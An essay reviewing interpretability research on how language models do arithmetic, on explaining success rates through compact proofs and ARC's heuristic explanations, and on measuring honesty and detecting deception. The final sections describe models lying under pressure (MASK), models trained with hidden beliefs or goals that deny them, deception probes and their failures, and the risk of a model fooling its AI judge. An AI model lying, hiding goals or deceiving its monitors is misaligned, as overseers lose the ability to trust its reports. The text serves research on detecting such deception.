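"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models studied represent each number by its position along a line and on several dials, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. A dial combined with a line makes a spiral, which the paper calls a helix. For 36 + 59, the ten-step dial would start at 6 and move 9 steps to 5, the last digit of 95. The two-step dial would show that the sum is odd. The line and the hundred-step dial carry information about the sum's size.

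To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers fitted it to the activations for one of the numbers and patched in the fitted version. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for an ordinary polynomial curve with as many terms. When they assigned numbers to the helix in random order, the patch had no relevant effect. This is the kind of test the previous section called for, because the mapping could have failed it.

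Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the numbers through the network. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, which later layers convert into scores for the possible answers.

The researchers could not isolate the calculation by which the neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn 36 and 59 into 95, but they suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric formulas as the Clock network. They note that Nanda and colleagues did not isolate the calculation in the small network either, although there the results of the step match the formulas closely. An explanation of why the answer is correct needs this step most. If the model does use the formulas, mathematics explains why the step gives the right result. At present, the evidence shows that a representation of the right sum appears and that the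 model uses it to answer.

The account is better at explaining the pattern of errors. When GPT-J gets a sum wrong and answers with a number, it is 10 too low 45.7 per cent of the time and 10 too high 27.9 per cent of the time. The model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score well. The scores also tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which helps to explain why the low errors are more common. Failing to carry would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but these should then be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

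GPT-J could use both a bag of heuristics and a trigonometric algorithm, because the same neuron can fit both descriptions. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, and it also represents one position in a cycle of ten. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features and object only that these are part of a larger mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods that work together, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had a weaker effect. The two studies disagree mainly about how much of the model's success a single algorithm explains, and neither study resolves this question.

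### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trace a single sum in more detail. In the pathway that estimates the sum, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 feeds into a feature for sums near 92. In the pathway for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5, so the model has in effect memorised this part of the addition table.

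These two pieces of information are enough to get the answer right. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 92 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. More generally, if the last digit is correct and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with that last digit is the right answer. An estimate of 89 would have been too far off, because it is closer to 85. This account is simplified, because the model's features raise and lower scores and do not literally choose the nearest number, but it explains how a rough calculation can give an exact result. It also explains why such a system would tend to miss by 10 when its estimate is too far off, as GPT-J often does.

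Lindsey and colleagues also tested the last-digit pathway outside explicit sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore helps add last digits in citations as well as in explicit sums, which makes it less likely that the model had just memorised "36 + 59 = 95".

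In a longer conversation, the model claimed to have added column by column and carried the 1. It might have used a different method there than for the bare sum, so the researchers traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same features.

The model's account misdescribes what it did, but it does prove that 36 + 59 is 95. Someone who wants to know whether to trust the answer could check it by following the steps. They would then know why 95 is correct, but not why the model answered correctly. That depended on a rough estimate and a memorised last digit. A model's written reasoning can be sound even if nothing in the model's computation corresponds to it, so sound reasoning does not by itself explain why the model got the answer right.

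The tracing explains how Haiku reached this one answer and much of why it was correct, but not how often Haiku adds correctly. An estimate that came within 3 for this sum might be off by 8 for another. Lindsey and colleagues traced a simplified copy of the model, then checked their findings by intervening on the original. They say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

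### Predicting where the errors fall

The most informative study of error patterns from 2026, *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues), uses a different model and much longer sums. It tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B treats every digit as a separate token and writes its answer from left to right, so it has to write each digit before the ones to its right, even though the carry comes from those columns.

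The researchers propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. The true quantity, Φ, is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. If the next two columns each add up to 9 and the rest are zeros, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99 and the correct carry is 0. A model that estimates Φ at 1.01 will carry 1 and write a digit that is one too high.

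If the estimates are off by random amounts that follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ, the chance of an error is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds z. The best fit to Qwen3-4B's errors was a σ of about 0.05. This gives a chance of error of about 42 per cent when Φ is 0.99, about 2 per cent when it is 0.9, and practically none when it is 1.5. The real errors of one digit up or down followed the same shape, with peaks near whole numbers, and the curve accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate.

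Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's last-layer activations in the direction that corresponds to a larger or smaller carry, and the digit changed. It took a smaller push when the activations were already close to the boundary between two digits. In another test, they used probes to read the column's total and the carry from the activations, then worked out the digit from these. This method got 86.7 per cent of digits correct. Supplying the true carry raised the figure to 96.0 per cent, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5 per cent, so the carry was the main source of error.

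This explains well which digits the model tends to get wrong, and it also implies which ones it should get right. It explains any one correct digit less completely, because Wen and colleagues have not found the circuit that produces the estimate. They have shown that the estimate is usually close to Φ and what happens when it is not, but they have not explained why it is usually close.

Carrying matters in Qwen3-4B but apparently not in GPT-J, possibly because the models split numbers into tokens differently. GPT-J reads 36 as one token, and Qwen3-4B reads it as two. Researchers often choose models with this in mind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for its arithmetic experiments because it is the only model considered that represents most two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic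 Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the neurons that follow arithmetic rules work in the same way for symbols, text and code. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem. All the language models discussed here are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest current models may not add in these ways.

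### Do heuristics explain accuracy?

A critic could say that only the modular network's correctness has a real explanation, because a theorem connects its method to the right answer. With a bag of heuristics, we can only observe that the rules usually favour the right number. On this view, a language model's accuracy is a statistical fact about how its rules happen to add up, and its success remains a coincidence even after we list the rules.

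*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) lends this critic some support. Beckmann and Queloz say that the modular network found a principle connecting all the sums in its training data, which they count as a form of understanding, but that language models more often combine many separate mechanisms, each too crude to work alone. They add that philosophers of science have long associated the deepest understanding with a small number of principles, so thousands of narrow rules look like a poor substitute.

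The obvious reply is that the statistical fact is the one that needs explaining, because GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong. A theorem implying that it always adds correctly would not describe GPT-J. A complicated explanation may be less satisfying than a simple one, but if the model uses thousands of rules, a simple explanation that leaves them out will be wrong about what happens when some of them fail.

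This reply is right about reliability, but it is too large a concession about single answers. The same weights and the same prompt always produce the same activations, so the rules active for 36 + 59 are not a matter of chance. Once a researcher has identified those rules, 95 can be shown to be correct from two facts of arithmetic, that the sum ends in 5 and that it is less than 5 away from 92. Statistics is needed only to work out how many other sums the model gets right.

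The critic is still right that a list of rules does not answer that question. A researcher would also have to know how often the rules that apply to a sum single out the right answer, and whether they tend to fail together. If each of nine rules favours the right answer over a rival 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them will favour it about 90 per cent of the time when their failures are independent, but only 70 per cent when they all fail on the same sums. Nikankin and colleagues show that the rules contribute to the models' accuracy, and Kantamneni and Tegmark explain why GPT-J's wrong answers are so often off by a multiple of 10. Neither study derives GPT-J's 80.5 per cent accuracy from its mechanism.

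## Explaining a success rate: proofs, estimates and surprise

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the time needed to solve a certain logic problem must grow with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow reported that month, in "The Exponential Time Refutation", that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check shows that the answer is right, but it doesn't explain why the model found it, and its result would have been the same if a person had written the proof.

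An explanation of why a model is usually right has to be about the model. We can measure how often it is right by running it on a sample of questions. If the true rate is 80 per cent, 1,600 random questions give an estimate that is typically within about one percentage point. But sampling doesn't explain why the model is right that often. Some researchers try instead to derive the rate from the weights, but nobody has yet done this for GPT-J's 80.5 per cent accuracy at addition.

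### Proving a lower bound

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

Each model has a single attention head, which gives larger numbers more attention and copies what it attends to. The attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. When the input is 12, 47, 30 and 45, the head gives 47 about 12 times as much attention as 45 and far more than the other two, so the model answers 47.

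A proof about such a model consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy of any model of this design. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does. A program that always returns zero gives a very short proof of a useless bound. Running the model on every sequence gives the exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion operations (2^47).

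The researchers devised 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without one trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The cubic proof is so named because the number of cases to check grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It works because the head averages the contributions of the numbers it attends to, so two distracting numbers together can do no more harm than the worse of them alone. To show that a model gets 10, 20, 47, 30 right, it is enough to check the sequences that end in 30, have 47 as their largest number, and otherwise contain 10 or 20 but never both. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee by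 less than five percentage points.

The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that small numbers get little attention. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. Worst-case assumptions lower the accuracy that can be proved, and the trick in the table recovers some of that loss. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the last number is small and nothing when it is large, while another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10, but taking the worst case for each part separately gives 0 for both, which proves only that the lead is at least 0. A researcher who knows that both parts depend on the last number can combine them first and prove that the lead is 10. In the real models, a trick of this kind doubled the accuracy that the researchers could prove.

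Better understanding should therefore shorten proofs, because a researcher who knows that some difference between inputs doesn't matter need not check both. To measure understanding, Gross and colleagues took the structure that a proof assumes as given and counted the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully. The brute-force proof leaves 64 scores for each of 2^24 sequences, or 2^30 numbers. The shorter proofs generally left fewer. Among proofs of similar length, the bound also tended to be tighter for models that fitted the simple account of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity, and cites further work with the method from 2024 and 2025.

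The method has difficulty with what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. The rule that larger numbers get more attention approximates the product of several grids of weights. When the researchers approximated each grid separately, every approximation left a small remainder. These remainders hardly matter in the actual models, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the researchers could prove only a trivial level of accuracy.

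Anyone trying to prove that the modular addition network gets its sums right would face the same problem, since the cosine formula leaves 5 per cent of the variation in its scores unexplained. Suppose 100 small errors each push a score up or down by 1. At worst they add up to 100, but if their directions are independent, the total is typically about 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors mostly cancel out. They also say that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

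### Assuming that there is no structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) attributes this to the difficulty of proving a *lack* of structure. For example, almost every mathematician believes that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it.

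ARC's alternative is the *heuristic explanation*, a best guess made by assuming that there is no structure beyond what people have pointed out. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating one tenth. The estimate would change if somebody found a pattern that favoured the digit 3, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else people discover. For the 100 small errors, the default assumption is that their directions are independent, which gives the figure of 10 rather than 100. ARC's heuristic explanation of the models that pick the largest number gave estimates much closer to their true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

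A best guess can be right by luck, so ARC also needed a way to judge explanations. *Surprise accounting* measures how surprising a fact remains once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The explanation also carries a penalty of its own, because otherwise a person could explain anything by listing enough convenient details.

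ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates. Its eight inputs, each true or false, feed two separate halves, and a final gate combines the two results. The wiring looks random, but the output is true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Cost of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
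| NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is treated as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate gives true unless both its inputs are false. If the inputs are random, the output is true three-quarters of the time, so each true output carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and all 256 carry 106.25 bits. Noticing that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds one more bit.

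The NOT gates, which turn true into false and false into true, follow a pattern. Where the original inputs enter, exactly one of each pair of corresponding connections in the two halves has a NOT. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. If the AND and OR gates were random, this would make corresponding points in the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation that starts at −1 and halves with each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. Both halves would then be false at the same time slightly less often, raising the chance of a true output from 0.75 to 0.78125. Each of the 15 pairs of connections could have matched or differed, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits and saves about as many.

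Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Since "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the second half always computes the opposite of the first. One of them must be true, so the final OR is always true. The seven pairs of gates add seven bits, which brings the total to 23, and no surprise is left. ARC had built the circuit by making one half at random, copying it and negating the copy, so there was no further structure to find.

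The example also shows that the measure can undervalue a partial explanation. The pattern of NOT gates accounts for 15 of the final 23 bits, but on its own it improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher halfway to a complete explanation could easily conclude that they had found nothing of value.

### When an explanation is complete

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, uses surprise to define full understanding. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into producing the model, with both measured in bits. If training had to pick one network out of about a thousand to get the behaviour, that is about ten bits of selection, so we should expect about ten bits of surprise.

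This gives a sensible result for the two identical lookup tables for single-digit sums. The answers run from 0 to 18, so a random entry has a 1 in 19 chance of being right, and a hundred right entries carry about 425 bits of surprise. The manufacturer selected every entry in the first table by copying it from a book, which accounts for those bits. Nobody selected the second table's entries, so its surprise remains unexplained.

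*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how demanding the standard is. The smallest network it analyses has 10 weights and identifies the smaller of two numbers. It multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results, and the coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions the answer is always right. In the other two it would always be right if the coefficients were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. ARC used this analysis to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The checks on the weights added up to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the selection done by training.

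ARC more or less understands a second network, which has 32 weights. It has not reached the same understanding of one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Its researchers discovered what several of the neurons compute. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they could not use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, so they consider their explanation incomplete. By that standard, the published accounts of how language models add are also incomplete.

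### Coincidences in mathematics

The test of unrelated causes, which fitted Thomas Nagel's example of deaths in a family, does not work for π or a logic circuit. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence turns up in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from Gowers's principle, which gives a reason to expect that a complete explanation exists.

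The reason for a success rate can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. For example, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. ARC points out that mathematicians had a good heuristic understanding of this bias even though they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

ARC tried to turn the principle into a statement that someone could refute. The statement concerns reversible circuits, which never map two inputs to the same output. Suppose such a circuit maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits, and no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about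 a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10^445.

Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is always some reason, and that it can be written down briefly. More exactly, it says that there is a single efficient checking program that accepts every circuit with the property when given some reasonably short string of advice, and rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

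If the conjecture allowed no mistakes, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. The 1 per cent allowance leaves room for reasons that make a property plausible without proving it. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

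Opinion on the no-coincidence principle is divided. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) stated a version for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* and said they were agnostic about whether it is true. The informal notes *refuting NCP* argue that the principle should hold for many systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. ARC says a counterexample might lead it to stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction.

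### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more practical test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a "mechanistic" method estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same computing time.

A mechanistic method may run the network on some inputs, but it must not assume that other inputs behave the same way. Suppose a network takes strings of 20 bits, and the best estimate of its average output from its known structure is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A pollster would estimate an average of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100 divided by about a million, or 0.0001, because the 100 results are known and the estimate for the other inputs is still 0. If the network does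 always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, but the method may not estimate 1 until it is given that explanation.

This makes it unusually clear how evidence for a success rate differs from a reason for it. It also explains why knowing a network's structure could save so much sampling. Suppose a network fails only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get 1 in 10^18, whereas seeing a single failure without that knowledge would take about 10^18 samples.

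ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, since the "explanation" could simply state the average. A figure such as 80.5 per cent answers only one question about the network, so the revised version requires estimates that are good on average across many randomly chosen questions. This is close to Woodward's requirement that an explanation answer what-if questions.

So far the method works for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks whose inputs follow a bell curve. If a unit's total follows a standard bell curve and the unit replaces negative totals with zero, one can calculate that its average output is about 0.40 without trying any inputs. Wu and colleagues do something similar for whole layers, working out approximately how the activations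 in one layer are distributed, including how they vary together, and using this to work out the distribution in the next.

For networks 256 units wide, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The methods did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, one of them estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30 per cent. A sample of 5,700 would usually not contain such an event.

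A network with random weights, however, has no success to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls random networks the "base case" and trained networks the "inductive step" that would follow. Training can make very specific relations among activations important, and the current method ignores most of these. In a June 2026 overview for ARC, one of its researchers wrote that the organisation did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that it had no clear definition of "mechanistic". In the same month, ARC announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates of random networks with eight hidden layers.

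In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano gives an example of what is missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves most randomly generated mathematics problems of some simple kind, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks a good explanation very likely exists, but that finding it is more likely than not to be much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

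### Does an explanation need a reader?

ARC accepts that an explanation of this kind may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and return the estimate. *AlgZoo* says the approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

On one view, a proof that no one can read isn't an explanation, because people who ask why a model is so often right want to understand something, and such a proof doesn't help them do that. Mathematicians also seem to want more than certainty from proofs. Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, even though a computer had already checked the original. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) quotes Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, who compares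 AI's part in another result to Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured", and asks whether anyone would care.

The opposite view is that the reasons for a fact do not depend on whether anyone can follow them. If a network's success depends on millions of small regularities, an account that a person can hold in memory will leave most of them out. It would be odd to conclude from the limits of human memory that the success has no explanation. ARC has a practical reason for taking this view, since it does not think it safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

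But the second view needs some other way to rule out bad explanations, because deriving the success rate from the weights is not enough. The brute-force proof derives it perfectly but explains nothing about why the models find the largest number, because it treats every sequence as a separate fact. Surprise accounting rules the proof out for the same reason, without referring to readers. If an unreadable account brought the total down as far as the 23-bit account did for the circuit, it would capture what the cases have in common, and it seems right to call that an explanation that nobody yet understands.

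People would still have to understand why the method can be trusted. No one reads the millions or trillions of operations in a compact proof, but a person can follow the argument that the result is never too high. ARC's priorities are consistent with this. In the *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* for its contest, ARC rewards the method that "most improves our understanding" of estimation, and expresses less interest in opaque code optimised by language models.

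Even a perfect explanation of a model's success rate may not explain why a particular answer is right. A model may be right 99 per cent of the time through one mechanism and right on a particular occasion through another. ARC hopes eventually to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to the June 2026 overview, however, nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

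All these methods also need a mathematical definition of success. Gross and colleagues' method works for any measure of performance that can be defined mathematically, given a description of how likely each input is. Both are easy to specify for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. The model scores 1 if its answer equals the largest number and 0 otherwise, and every sequence is equally likely. No one has a comparable formula for honesty, which depends on what the model takes to be true as well as on what it writes. Nor can anyone list the conversations that users will have. The overview calls choosing what to aim for the most neglected part of ARC's programme.

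Another AI system could judge the model's reports, as ARC suggests for catastrophic outputs. The judge's verdict is a well-defined function of the report, so in principle someone could derive from the weights that the judge approves 99 per cent of the time. But ARC warns that a model cleverer than its judge could learn to fool it, and the same derivation would also be valid for a dishonest model that had learned what the judge accepts.

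## Honesty: what internal evidence explains

A student believes that an exam is on Friday. To make trouble for a rival, he tells her that it is on Thursday, but he has the date wrong and the exam is on Thursday. His statement is accurate but dishonest, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Comparing a model's outputs with the facts therefore cannot establish that the model is honest.

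Williams and colleagues set out the usual philosophical definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. A footballer can deceive a defender with a feint, without making any statement. A weaker definition would count a model as deceptive whenever it persistently gives outputs that predictably mislead users. This avoids hard questions about whether models have beliefs and intentions, but it also makes a model's internals irrelevant to whether it is deceptive, so anyone who hopes to detect deception from activations needs the usual definition.

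### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues measure honesty and accuracy separately, using about 1,500 test cases. Each case concerns a fact known to the researchers, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). They give the model a reason to say something false and record what it states. In separate conversations, they ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, adding two indirect questions when the fact has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

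*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. For example, some prompts ask the model to invent statistics, and others ask it to stand by a falsehood it has already told.

A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the facts, and it lies if its statement differs from its belief. This gives four possibilities for the poverty rate:

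| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

The last row is like the student's remark about the exam, since the statement happens to be true.

Ren and colleagues found that, among ten leading models of the time, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A test that treated accuracy as honesty would therefore have ranked many less honest models above more honest ones.

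The honesty score counts evasions as not lying, so a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues also built the intent to mislead into the situations and did not check whether the model had it. They did ask GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had answered truthfully, and its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is some evidence that the labels identify lies, though it relies on a model's report about itself.

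### How researchers build a deception probe

MASK measures how often models contradict themselves under pressure but not what happens inside them when they do. Most attempts to find out use probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one of the best known in 2025, to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone in order to achieve something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it in roughly these steps:

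1. Take a simple statement of fact and cut off the last five words. Present the rest as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive.
2. Record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Score a new reply by averaging the classifier's output over its tokens.
5. Set the threshold so that the probe flags only 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

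The classifier usually has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of the probe's own weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of deception. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 1, the probe's weights are 1.5 and −1, and b is −0.5. The total is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations. The reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reads layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and sets the threshold with 1,000 ordinary exchanges.

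Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random dishonest example a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of them when the threshold allowed 2 per cent false alarms, and 18.9 per cent when it allowed 1 per cent.

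The same experiment shows that a probe's good score can be weak evidence of what a model believes. The reports came from Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of what Gemini had done. The probe must therefore have relied on the written record and on how GLM represented it. This may be useful for catching false reports, but it cannot explain why Gemini made them.

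### Early truth probes

The first probes of this kind tested for truth rather than lying. Burns and colleagues in 2022, and separately Azaria and Mitchell in 2023, found that a classifier could often predict from a model's activations whether a statement in the input was true. Azaria and Mitchell's title nevertheless refers to lying: "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested these probes and found that they often relied on features that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere. For instance, probes trained on affirmative statements did badly on statements containing "not". A probe might also track what people commonly say. Most familiar statements about geography are true, so such a probe could do well on a geography test but misclassify the popular false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible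 from the Moon.

Levinstein and Herrmann also objected that a state carrying information about whether a statement is true does not count as a belief unless the system uses it. As Williams and colleagues explain, a later study by Marks and Tegmark addressed both objections. They designed new sets of statements to test generalisation. To test whether models used the information, they shifted activations along the direction that their probe had found, and models then treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

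The early probes showed only a correlation, while Marks and Tegmark showed causal influence. Their result is good evidence that models use a representation of whether a statement is true. But it concerns how a model processes a statement, and a model that can tell true statements from false ones could use this ability to lie.

### From instructed lies to hidden goals

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

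They then asked whether probes that catch instructed lies also catch lies that a model has learned to tell in training. This is hard to test because a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or acquired a reflex that has nothing to do with belief.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs would affect other tasks. One kind assumes the user is a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it replies that it has no information. The versions based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the assumed gender in 78 per cent of new situations where it was relevant.

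Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on instructed lies. The table gives their median balanced accuracy, which averages the proportion of lies caught and the proportion of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
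| A classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another model that read the written reasoning did better, scoring 0.82, but the researchers had used that reasoning to choose which replies counted as lies. Training does not account for the whole drop. The first and third detectors also did badly when Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model written instructions to keep the user's gender secret. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on that model, so its later drop probably came from training.

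Some larger probes have since done better. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations, including many in which the model gives a false answer and then replies "yes" when the user asks whether that answer was accurate. A careful reader could catch nearly all of these lies from the text, but the researchers then tested the probes on falsehoods that no reader could catch.

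In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one of them to pursue it, so the same denial was a lie only when that model gave it. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which shows that it used more than the text of the transcript.

Two models with different training differ in many ways, however, so denials also need to be compared within one model. For each of eight models, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared denials of the goal the model had with denials of goals it did not have. The median AUROC was 0.908. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own best probes had reached about 0.75 on their set.

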